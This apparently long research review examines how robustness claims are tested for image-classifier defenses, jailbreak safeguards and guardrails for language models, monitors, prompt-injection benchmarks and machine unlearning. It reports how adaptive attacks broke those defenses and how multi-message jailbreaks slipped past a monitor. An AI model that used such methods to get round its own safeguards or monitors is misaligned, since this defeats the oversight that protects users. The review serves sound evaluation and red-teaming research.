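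A third paper included results that could have warned readers its defense was weaker than claimed. The defense, thermometer encoding, recodes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from altered pictures, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access. Yet pictures altered using a different model cut accuracy to 67%. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for this pattern, in which an attacker with less knowledge does better. More knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so the full-access attack must have been faulty. The corrected accuracy was 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

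Two of the nine defenses held up, and both were forms of adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues. The other was introduced in a paper that tested it with a strong attack and claimed just 16% accuracy against changes of up to 0.015 per pixel.

Some papers left out qualifications about their scope, so readers could not take them into account. Athalye and colleagues cite private correspondence for two of these. According to that correspondence, one method was not intended as a defense, and another might be stronger against an attacker without complete information about part of the process.

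### Thirteen tested defenses in 2020

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defenses were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, one third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. To find out whether these better-tested defenses were robust, Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers to illustrate different ideas, and they reported on every defense they initially selected. All thirteen claimed white-box robustness but turned out to be weaker than claimed.

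The trend is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the samples differ. The 2017 sample consisted of detectors, the 2018 sample covered one conference, and the 2020 sample was chosen by hand for variety. "Nearly all" also seems to overstate the 2020 result, since the team recorded in its case notes that three of the thirteen papers had no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks. The later figure of 58% for backdoor defenses suggests that the practice spread unevenly.

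The table compares reported and corrected accuracy for some of the defenses in the last two studies. The first row is for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the others are for CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Largest change per pixel | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy on re-evaluation | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
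| PixelDefend | 0.031 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 0.031 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 0.031 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference | 0.031 | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
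| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 0.031 | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Some defenses remained partly robust, but little of that robustness came from their new ideas. Mixup inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, scored within two percentage points of the 42.5% that the same classifier scored without it. Asymmetrical adversarial training scored below ordinary adversarial training.

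One common reason the original tests missed so much was that researchers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Another was that the attack was optimized for a slightly wrong goal. The test of asymmetrical adversarial training, for example, used part of its permitted change to the input to fool components that did not need fooling. Tramèr and colleagues had expected that defense to survive because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

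In other cases the original evaluation stopped the attack too early. The ensemble diversity paper trains several models to give different wrong answers, and it ran its main attacks for only ten steps. Larger steps and longer runs of the same attack removed most of the claimed robustness. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, running the attack for 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeating it three times per picture cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack then lowered accuracy to 5%, and a few more repeats lowered it to zero.

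One defense had a reported accuracy of more than 75% on handwritten digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels. That claim was implausible as stated, because earlier work had shown that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. In the re-evaluation, attacks succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, about the same as for a classifier with no defense.

Twelve of the thirteen defense teams confirmed the results, and the other did not reply. Access to code had also improved. It was available for three of the ten methods in 2017, complete for four of the nine defenses in 2018, and available at least on request for all thirteen in 2020. Papers had become more open and more explicit about their attackers over these three years, but their claims still did not hold. The attacker who knows the defense was largely missing from the papers in 2017, and by 2020 most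 papers named that attacker but tested a weak version.

### Why a few fixed attacks overstate robustness

Even well-run attacks can give a misleading total if authors report them one at a time. In an invented example, a classifier correctly labels 620 of 1,000 images altered with attack A, and 500 when the same images are altered with attack B. It labels only 310 of the images correctly in both cases.

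A paper might report 62% accuracy against attack A and 50% against attack B on the same 1,000 images. A white-box attacker can try both attacks on each image and keep whichever works. If only 310 images survive both, robust accuracy is at most 31%, not the 50% a reader would naturally take as the worst case. A third attack might lower this figure further but can't raise it.

In symbols, let s(a, x) be 1 if image x keeps its correct label under attack a, and 0 if not. Reporting attacks separately and taking the lowest score gives

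min over a of [ average over x of s(a, x) ],

whereas an attacker who can choose for each image faces

average over x of [ min over a of s(a, x) ].

The second number can never be larger than the first. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the second.

The separate scores leave a wide range for the combined one. If 620 of 1,000 images survive one attack and 500 survive the other, between 120 and 500 survive both, depending on how much the attacks overlap. A long list of attacks can therefore be weak evidence. The ensemble diversity paper listed many, but three were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too.

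Some recent papers report the combined figure. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right unaltered and under each of four attacks. Two of the four are the same attack run for 20 and 100 steps, so the combination is less varied than it sounds. However, the paper also gives results for a stronger standard test.

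### Defenses judged outside their scope

DeepSec, the testing platform mentioned earlier, made a larger error by averaging over attacks. In the invented example, that would give 56%, nearly twice the true upper limit. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, objects that security depends on the worst case. DeepSec also averaged over different kinds of limit on the attacker. A score of 60% then describes an attacker who fails 60% of the time when choosing both the type of limit and the attack at random, which no real attacker would do.

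DeepSec tested most of the defenses it included outside their stated scope, which made the tests too harsh as a check on what the papers had claimed. On CIFAR-10 it allowed changes of 0.1 and 0.2 per pixel, about three and six times the usual bound. Elsewhere the bound reached 0.6, which allows the gray-square attack described earlier.

DeepSec's tests were too lenient. Its developers prepared their altered pictures on an undefended model and then replayed them on the defended ones, so none of the attacks was tailored to the defense it was meant to test. Some of the attacks also contained errors: one fooled the classifier 30.4% of the time in DeepSec's version and 66% of the time in Carlini's. The developers concluded that all the defenses were "more or less" effective, although most of them offered no robustness against the best attacks then known.

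These errors can raise or lower a DeepSec score, so the score is weak evidence about a paper's claim. A low score might come from an attack that the paper had excluded, and a high one from an attack that did not take the defense into account. The case also shows that stating a claim's scope prevents misjudgment only if later evaluators read it.

### Precise rules that match no attacker

The three re-evaluations took each paper's threat model as given. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether those threat models describe any real attacker. They find that well over fifty papers use much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly. Many of the papers don't state these rules clearly, so the team partly inferred them from the papers' test procedures.

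"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" sorts attackers by what they can submit. The most restricted can only make changes that a person won't notice. Others must preserve the original content, avoid looking suspicious, or deliver a payload such as an advertisement, and some can submit anything. The paper gives no convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers belong in the first group, though its researchers looked for one. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but viewers will tolerate a cropped picture. A malware author needs a program that works and has no reason to start from a random existing one. A common example in the literature is a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over takes less skill and always works.

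The team also tested a classifier of handwritten digits, trained by Mądry and colleagues, that nobody had broken within its stated bound. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker could ignore the bound and only had to keep the digit readable. This attack was outside the defense's stated scope, but such an attacker seems much more common in practice.

The simplest attack, called the "test set attack", is to submit an unmodified picture and hope the classifier gets it wrong. This can work because every classifier makes some errors on its ordinary test pictures. Many defenses increase those errors, which makes the attack easier.

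Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed on this point in the paper. He thinks the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. How much ordinary accuracy to give up depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison he cites, a defended model was worth using only if the kind of attacker it was designed to resist was present at least 7.1% of the time.

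This critique asks whether a paper's claim is useful, while the re-evaluations test whether it is true, and a paper can pass either test and fail the other. The digit experiment also supports the earlier point that testing within the standard pixel bounds can show that a defense is bad but not that it is good. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask authors who cite security as their motive to name at least one real system that fits their threat model.

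### Where evaluation stands in 2025 and 2026

Testing is much more standardized than it was in 2020. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), the usual tool is AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. It supplies the scores for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents AutoAttack as a response to the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, because it combines different attacks and automatically checks that they have finished. This check would have shown that a ten-step test like the one for ensemble diversity stopped too early.

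*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the RobustBench results for 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers from 2018 to 2024, all tested with the usual limit of about 0.031 on the change to each pixel. On average, they labeled 53.44% of pictures correctly under attack. The best reached 75.28%, compared with 45.8% for the classifier of Mądry and colleagues in 2017 under an older attack. Almost all of this progress came through adversarial training, but the best classifier still mislabels about one picture in four under attack, and attackers may make larger changes than the tests allow.

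Bunzel's main subject is the cost in ordinary accuracy. That best classifier gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, while the best undefended one gets 99.5%. Its error rate on ordinary pictures is therefore nearly thirteen times as high, which matters for the test set attack. The same figures also allow a version of Goodfellow's comparison. Let c be the accuracy that a defense gives up on ordinary pictures and r the accuracy that it gains under attack. The defense pays off if the share of pictures that come from attackers is greater than

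c / (c + r).

If the undefended classifier gets nothing right under attack, the best defended one breaks even at 5.9/(5.9 + 75.28), or about 7%. The average classifier on the list breaks even at about 18%. Both thresholds are minimums, because an attack stronger than AutoAttack would lower r and raise them.

A standard test creates a new risk, because authors may treat passing it as proof of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues warned that no automated tool could replace attacks designed by hand. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the defenses that Tramèr's team studied, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many defenses that detect altered pictures. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examines a defense that had scored well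 under AutoAttack and shown other signs of real robustness. A misleading gradient had again made the defense look more robust than it was.

Researchers still disagree about how to test purification, which uses a generative model to redraw a picture before classification to try to remove any alterations. PixelDefend was an early example. Newer versions use diffusion models, which add noise to a picture and then remove it step by step. DiffPure, a well-known one, had a reported accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), later researchers recommended a different attack and put the figure at around 46.84%. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one attack on a diffusion purifier left 69% accuracy. A more successful attack, which took two days on two high-end processors, reduced average accuracy to 28.1%, with an estimated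 worst case of 14.1%.

Part of the problem is that newer defenses are still tested with an attack designed in 2018 for older ones. Athalye and colleagues introduced it for defenses that preprocess the picture, and its usual form assumes that the preprocessing barely changes the picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this is roughly true of blurring and compression but not of diffusion purifiers, which noticeably alter even clean pictures. The attack is therefore much weaker against purifiers, and a purifier can withstand it for that reason alone. Tramèr and colleagues had criticized this kind of reliance on adaptive attacks designed for other defenses.

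Papers on new purifiers now describe their attackers in more detail. *PurSAMERE* (2026) gives a thorough account of what its attacker knows, which includes the classifier, the purification process and the random numbers that process uses. The paper reports 69.08% accuracy against this attacker, compared with 39.16% for the best earlier method. But the attack only approximates the purifier's gradient, so the reliability of the 69.08% figure depends on how good that approximation is.

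The computing these tests require also limits them. *NADD* (2026) reports accuracy under adaptive attack for only 512 randomly chosen pictures, because attacking a diffusion model takes so much computing. With that sample, the margin of error is about four percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, so small differences between defenses are weak evidence that one is better. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test pictures and a reduced version of AutoAttack. The paper states both shortcuts and estimates that its scores are about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard, so readers can correct for the difference.

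In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) call robustness testing "inconsistent and unreliable", which they blame partly on unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. They built a benchmark that ranks implementations of attacks so that researchers can check an attack before relying on it, which could have helped DeepSec's developers.

Tests have also moved beyond small photographs to AI agents that act on what they see on web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) first assumes that whoever supplies a page doesn't know how the agent cleans up its images, then drops that assumption. With ordinary image compression as the defense, accuracy under attack was 40.0% with the assumption and 8.3% without it. The test covered only 60 pages, but the top of the 95% interval for the 8.3% figure, 16.7%, is still less than half of 40.0%.

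## Safeguards for language models

Research on language models has no equivalent of the bound of 0.031 per pixel, which gave researchers on image classifiers a shared, if artificial, scope. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Defenses against jailbreaks include guardrails, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs, and methods that alter a prompt before it reaches the model.

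### Why scope is harder to state for text

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, explain why the pixel bound has no counterpart for language models. Changing a picture too much changes its correct label, so the attacker has to stay close to the original. A jailbreak has no such constraint, because a model should never give out harmful content, whatever the prompt. The attacker may type anything, so the set A in the claim P(f, a) ≥ τ has no natural boundary.

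Some of those prompts reveal no weakness even though they produce harmful output, as when a user supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. Rando and colleagues see no general standard for which prompts count as valid attacks. Many papers also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. Retraining is a real threat because an attacker who wants dangerous information from a language model doesn't care whether the model loses its other abilities. Allowing it would be pointless for an image classifier, since the attacker could simply train the classifier to be wrong.

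The performance P is just as unsettled, because someone has to decide which answers are harmful. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a standard test from an industry consortium, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not always reproduce the success rates reported in attack papers. They attribute this partly to the lack of a standard definition of success. In some studies it means the model did not explicitly refuse, in others that it made a real attempt to answer, and in others that the answer achieved the harmful aim.

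The paper's own standard separately scores whether an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives material help. When nine people rated the same 40 answers, their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two parts. People can apparently agree that an answer is unsafe without agreeing on why.

Most papers use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether an attack succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common evaluators on the same human-labeled answers. In one set, people counted 73 of 330 answers as successful jailbreaks. The best evaluator matched the human labels on 95.2% of the answers, and the judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used test, matched them on 85.5%. Its scores imply that the JailbreakBench judge counted 85 successes, including 30 that people had labeled failures,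 and missed 18 real ones. The success rate it measured, 26%, is close to the human figure of 22% only because its errors partly cancel out. Rando and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a defense gets a perfect score by definition because it internally uses the same judge that later scores it.

They also report the more hopeful view that jailbreaks might be a simpler problem than adversarial images because a defense only has to prevent one kind of behavior. That may be true, but it would first require agreement on what that behavior is.

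Finally, the attacks in T, the set that researchers actually run, are weaker for text. An automated search can find strong attacks on a picture by following the gradient, but text changes in whole words or characters, and in 2025 people still found better jailbreaks than automated methods did. A low measured success rate is therefore weaker evidence of safety for text than for pictures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that twelve recent defenses did far worse against attackers who adapted than their original papers had reported. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes it harder to identify the version tested, a problem Evertz and colleagues already found in most of the 72 papers they reviewed.

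### How papers stated their scope in 2026

Without a standard bound, each paper has to describe its attackers in its own words. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) defines them mainly by what they know. Its defense inserts punctuation at chosen points in a prompt to disrupt the precise wording that many jailbreaks depend on. The weakest of its three attackers does not know that a defense exists. The second knows that something alters the prompt, but not the rule it follows. The third knows the rule and can optimize against it.

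Their experiments cover only the weakest attacker. They ran 22 types of ready-made jailbreak on 33 models, and a judge scored each answer from 0 (no help) to 10 (full compliance). The share of answers scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. They call the second attacker realistic but did not test it, and for the third they "claim no robustness". They state in the abstract that they did not consider adaptive attackers, which makes this limitation more prominent than those in most of the medical papers.

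Excluding the third attacker is hard to reconcile with Kerckhoffs's principle. The rule is fixed, and the paper illustrates it in a figure. An operator could train a new rule, but at the paper's settings that takes about 1.2 million calls to the model and as many to the judge, so the rule is not a secret that a defender can easily replace after a leak.

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits its threat model mainly by type of attack. In this defense, one language model component reduces a prompt to a structured outline, and another rebuilds the prompt from that outline. DoubtProbe then checks whether anything important is missing. A second check looks for harmful intent in the original prompt. The paper assumes that the attacker can type any text but sees only the final reply. It excludes attacks through images, tampering with training, and instructions planted in documents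 or tools that the model uses.

DoubtProbe tests its defense better than AlcaTRAz does but states the attacker's knowledge less clearly. Attacks using fixed prompts succeeded 3.3% of the time on average. Three attack programs that revise their prompts in response to the defended system were also tested on 100 harmful goals, and they succeeded 4%, 10% and 22% of the time. With 100 goals, the 95% interval for the last figure runs from about 15% to 31%. Others developed all three programs for other targets, so an attack designed around DoubtProbe's two checks might do better. The threat model lists what the attacker cannot see inside the defense but doesn't specify whether the attacker knows how the method works.

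The MLCommons benchmark measures models rather than proposing a defense, but it also needs a defined scope. Maple and colleagues limit it to a single text prompt from an attacker with no inside access. They exclude longer conversations, images, agents that use tools, and changes to a model's weights. Across eight models, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain harmful requests to 18.65% for jailbreaks. The team withholds the list of attacks so that developers can't train against it. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents readers from checking how well the tested attacks cover the stated scope.

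Later evaluators can respect a defense's scope, though DeepSec's developers did not. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retests several published safeguards with a harder attack than their developers had used, and describes the results as "not a correction of the original papers". In this report's terms, it does not present the failures as breaks inside scope.

### An audit of six assumptions

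Some assumptions never appear in a threat model because they are built into how the defense works. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried to state and test these assumptions for six defenses. For each defense, they asked whether jailbreaks in fluent, ordinary language would violate the assumption and predicted what the failure would look like in the data. They fixed the predictions before looking at the results.

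The study tested the defenses on six models that anyone can download, using 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, and collected 13,800 records. With no defense, four of the models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56, for an average attack success rate of 13.3%.

| Defense | Assumption | Where the assumption appears | Predicted sign of failure | Result |
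|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks the attack | Condition of a proof | Success rate no lower than with no defense | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | The attack is a short addition at the end | Condition of a proof | Same rate however much text the defense deletes | 13.2% at all three settings |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masking and refilling words removes the attack | Implied by the design | Results follow the model, not the defense | 10.7% |
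| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording breaks the attack | Implied by the design | Success rate no lower than with no defense | 16.0% |
| Sequential monitor | Suspicion builds up over a conversation | Implied until the auditors chose a decision rule | Few or late alarms | No alarm for 87.9% of successful attacks |
| Perplexity filter | Attack text is statistically unusual | Stated as a limit of the method | Almost no detections | 0 detections in 3,000 records |

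These failures differ in kind. The results for SmoothLLM, Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter are breaks outside scope. The proofs behind the first two remain valid because they never covered attacks that spread their meaning over the whole prompt, and a stated limitation of the perplexity filter was that it misses prompts written by people. The results for the two defenses that reword or refill the prompt are closer to breaks without stated scope, because the auditors had to work out the assumption from the design.

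The monitor comes closest to failing within its intended scope. Its developers built it for harmful tasks split over several messages and reported that it stopped 93% of them on their own test set. The audit used attacks of the same general type, and the monitor caught only 12% of the successful ones. However, the original paper did not specify how to turn the monitor's scores into a decision, so the auditors supplied a rule. Half of their runs scored messages by keywords instead of with a language model, and the audit pools the two sets of runs. These choices may explain some of the failure.

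The audit also reports that defenses can make a model less safe. In 11 of the 30 model-defense combinations tested on single prompts, attacks succeeded more often than on the same model with no defense. The largest increase was for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, from 24% to 38%. This finding needs more caution than Pratap and colleagues give it. Five of the 11 increases, some as large as 11 percentage points, involve Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter, which only block a prompt or let it through and so can't make a model answer something it would otherwise refuse. These increases probably come from differences between runs or in judging. If chance can produce an 11-point increase, it might also explain the 14-point increase for SmoothLLM, and the audit did not adjust its p-value of 0.03 for the 30 comparisons.

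One prediction, that the results would depend on the model, was also too vague to be proven wrong. Under Self-Denoised Smoothing, the attack success rate on Granite fell from 56% to 28%, a large and statistically significant improvement. Because Phi-4 got worse, the auditors count the overall pattern as confirming the prediction.

The scope of the test mattered more than the choice of defense. When the attacker could spread a request over four messages, success rates with the monitor running ranged from 5.0% to 75.7% across the same six models. The highest rate was for DeepSeek-R1, which a benchmark limited to single prompts would have ranked among the safest because it refused every single-prompt attack when undefended.

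The auditors assumed an attacker who does not know which defense is in place. The failures are stronger evidence against the defenses because these attackers made no effort to get around them. The auditors mainly recommend that every defense paper publish the assumption it depends on in a form that others can test.

### How much the guardrail contributes

A low attack success rate may reflect the model's own resistance more than the defense being tested. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that plant instructions in material an AI agent reads, a fixed attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defense, so every defense tested against that attack on that model would look nearly perfect.

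Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a different team from the one behind TRADES, measured the two contributions separately. A guarded system can refuse in two ways: the guardrail blocks the prompt, or the model declines to answer. Published results usually add the two together. A blocked prompt never reaches the model, and the system returns a fixed sentence instead, so counting that sentence gives the exact number of blocks. A judge then counts refusals among the remaining answers. If G is the number of blocks and M the number of refusals by the model, the guardrail's share is

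G / (G + M).

The team measured this share for one text guardrail in front of two models, with requests disguised in two ways and 100 prompts for each combination.

| What the guardrail received | Blocks by the guardrail (G) | Refusals by the model (M) | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | all | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
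| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The third setting, in which the guardrail receives the plain request, cannot occur in real use because the attacker sends only the disguised one. It can occur in a test, since test data often store the two requests together and the test code can pass the wrong one to the guardrail. Attacks succeeded 1% of the time in this setting, compared with 25% to 48% when the guardrail received what the attacker had sent. The two settings would normally have the same description in a results table.

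This is an assumption about the defender, which the usual three-part threat model does not cover. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues limits what a test may withhold from the attacker, while Zhang and colleagues ask what a test may give the defense.

The effect depends on how a defense uses the text. For a defense that describes an attached image in words and may then rewrite its answer, the largest measured benefit shrank from 63 percentage points to 3 once the defense received only what the attacker had sent. Semantic Smoothing scored about the same either way because it works by rewording the prompt. It cut the attack success rate from 57% to 2% against one disguise, but attacks using the other still succeeded 30% to 49% of the time. In the first audit, it did not help at all against fluent prompts. The same defense can therefore appear highly effective or useless depending on which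 attacks a paper includes.

The guardrail's share differs from its benefit. In one of the four combinations, the guardrail blocked 28 of 100 prompts, but attack success fell only from 57% to 48%, so about 19 of the blocked prompts seem to have been ones that would have failed anyway. The team makes the same distinction and reports the change in attack success separately.

It is unknown how far this problem has affected published results. The team read the code of four other test setups and of a widely used benchmark, which stores both versions of each request side by side without marking which is which. They found no published figure that the problem had inflated. They describe a hazard in how test code is built and do not claim that errors are widespread in the field.

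### Whether a disclaimer is enough

One argument for giving credit to a defense like *AlcaTRAz*, whose weak testing is disclosed, is that the claim is honest and can be checked. Anyone can rerun the fixed attacks, and an attacker who knows the rule does not refute the claim. Attackers who reuse fixed prompts also exist. The first audit drew its prompts from public forums and code repositories, where anyone can copy them. A lightweight filter that stops some of those prompts may be worth having as one layer among several, which is how Reš and colleagues present theirs.

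*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* also argues that the field treats defenses unfairly, since researchers routinely test attacks under favorable conditions while defenses face a stricter standard that few can meet. If reviewers accepted only defenses that withstand every adaptive attacker, authors might become less willing to admit which attackers they had left out.

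The main counterargument is that a disclaimer does not make a comparison reliable. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares two simple defenses on the same model, one that reminds the model to be safe and one that marks part of the prompt as data. Fixed attacks showed no real difference between them, succeeding 8.0% of the time against the first and 7.0% against the second. Adaptive attacks succeeded 16.3% and 31.3% of the time. Someone choosing by the fixed-attack results could easily have picked the second defense, which adaptive attacks defeated about twice as often. *AlcaTRAz* reports the best combined score for safety and usefulness in 73.4% of its comparisons with three other defenses, but those comparisons use only fixed attacks. The paper also notes that adaptive attacks mostly succeed more than 95% of the time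 against SmoothLLM, which alters prompts in a similar way.

A basic adaptive test can be small. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proposes a detector for unsafe text and tests it against a strong attack on 50 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 98% of them with one model and 94% with another, and the detector flagged none. Fifty requests are enough to show a failure this large, since the 95% interval for the 98% figure starts at about 90%. The paper limits its claim to unsafe inputs from people who do not adapt to the detector. That scope is nearly the same as that of *AlcaTRAz*, but this paper also reports what happens outside it. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) also uses 50 prompts for its adaptive attack, and notes that testing against one such attack does not establish robustness to all of them.

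Rando and colleagues ask authors to say whether a paper is meant to improve real-world security or scientific understanding, and ask reviewers to judge it accordingly. By that standard, a disclaimer alone seems acceptable in a paper that explores whether a learned pattern of punctuation can disrupt jailbreaks. But a paper that recommends its defense for deployment, even as one layer among several, should include at least a small test against an attacker who knows how the defense works.

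## Machine unlearning

The safeguards described so far leave dangerous knowledge in a language model and try to stop the model from revealing it. Machine unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, so that a jailbreak could not extract it. Developers also use unlearning to remove copyrighted text and to meet legal demands to delete a person's data. Related methods remove subjects from image generators.

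### What unlearning promises

The surest way to remove something from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain from scratch. That costs too much for a large language model, so researchers adjust the existing model to try to approximate the result of retraining. The forget set is the material they want to remove, and the retain set is the material they want to keep.

Let f_U be the unlearned model and f_R a model trained without the forget set. Let K(f, a) be how much of the forgotten material a tester a can get out of model f. Unlearning then promises that

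K(f_U, a) ≈ K(f_R, a) for every tester a in A,

and that the model still performs as before on everything else. As before, A is the scope of the claim, which here depends on who does the testing.

If a paper claims protection only against ordinary users, who just ask questions, it needs to test the model on new questions in several formats. Some should mix forgotten and retained material, because real people don't keep the two apart. If the paper also claims protection against users who search for a prompt that reveals the forgotten material, it needs to test adaptive attacks on enough topics to estimate how often they succeed.

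Someone with the model's weights can try to recover the unlearned knowledge by training the model further, which researchers call relearning. A test of relearning has to give f_R the same extra training, since any model learns something from more data. When the concern is privacy, the tester instead wants to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

### Warnings in the original papers

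Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, used about one hour of processor time to make a Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. They scored its answers to 300 prompts for familiarity with the books, and the score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. In the abstract, they claim to "effectively erase" the model's ability to recall such content.

The rest of the paper is more careful. It reports that the model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. The researchers warn that tests based on prompts could "potentially be blind to more adversarial means of extracting information", and they released the model so that others could try such methods.

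Other papers soon challenged Eldan and Russinovich's claim to have removed Harry Potter from a model. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argues in its subtitle that doing so is "harder than reported". *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) got facts about the books out of the model by asking in Russian, which any Russian speaker might do without intending an attack. Eldan and Russinovich never said which testers their claim covered, so these results broke a claim with no stated scope, though a reader who knew only the abstract would have taken them as refutations.

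*TOFU* (2024) made comparison with f_R affordable. This benchmark has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compare it with a model that learned only about the others. They score both models on the forgotten questions and measure the largest gap between the two distributions of scores,

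D = max over t of |F_U(t) − F_R(t)|,

where F(t) is the share of scores at or below t. The p-value of this gap, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, serves as the "forget quality". A high value means that the test can't tell the two models apart.

The p-value also depends on the number of questions. Forgetting 1% of the authors involves only 40 questions, so D must reach about 0.3 before the p-value drops below the usual threshold of 0.05. Forgetting 10% involves 400 questions, and a D of about 0.1 is enough. An unlearned model with the same leftover trace could therefore pass at 1% and fail at 10%.

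The TOFU paper lists what its benchmark misses. The benchmark covers forgetting everything about a person, but not forgetting a single fact or a bad behavior. It also gives researchers the exact forget and retain sets, which they would have to find for themselves in practice. All four simple methods tested on the benchmark did poorly.

For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Their unlearning method cut one model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

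This paper has the clearest threat model of the three. Its attackers reach the model through a company's interface and see its outputs but not its internal workings. The paper excludes models with downloadable weights, because attackers could "trivially" put the knowledge back. It reports an experiment in which further training on cybersecurity text restored the model's score.

That scope does include users who search for a revealing prompt. The introduction states that adversarial attacks cannot recover the unlearned knowledge, but the evidence for this is thin. The team ran an automated prompt search on two questions. The search got answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. A search that worked on half of all questions would still fail on both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time.

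### Harmless changes to the benchmarks

In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) examined how far such benchmark scores can be trusted. They began with the 72 papers from 2024 in a public list of research on unlearning in language models. Of these, 82% used separate sets of forget and retain questions in their evaluations. Almost half used one of the five most popular benchmarks, and TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. Papers that used the top five received about 80% of the sample's citations. The team acknowledges that the list may reflect its curator's choices.

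They also state that most unlearning papers do not give an explicit threat model, but they give no count. If "most" refers to these 72 papers, fewer than half (at most 35) state one. But the claim may be about the whole field, and they do not say what counts as explicit. The phrase "API-access threat model" used by Li and colleagues presumably would, but a general warning about adversarial prompts might not.

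Thaker and colleagues had no stated threat models to work from, so they assumed the weakest reasonable tester. This tester asks coherent English questions about the benchmark's topic, runs no automated search and has no access to the model's weights.

They first joined two TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model that had never learned about the first author made up an answer about them but answered the other question correctly. Unlearned models generally treated both authors the same way. One trained to decline questions about forgotten authors refused to answer either part. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to spot forbidden questions, answered both parts correctly in one example, revealing information it was supposed to hide. More often, both methods refused the whole request, and they scored much lower on the retained author's question than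 when it was asked alone. Gradient ascent, a cruder method with lower scores on the original benchmark, was hardly affected.

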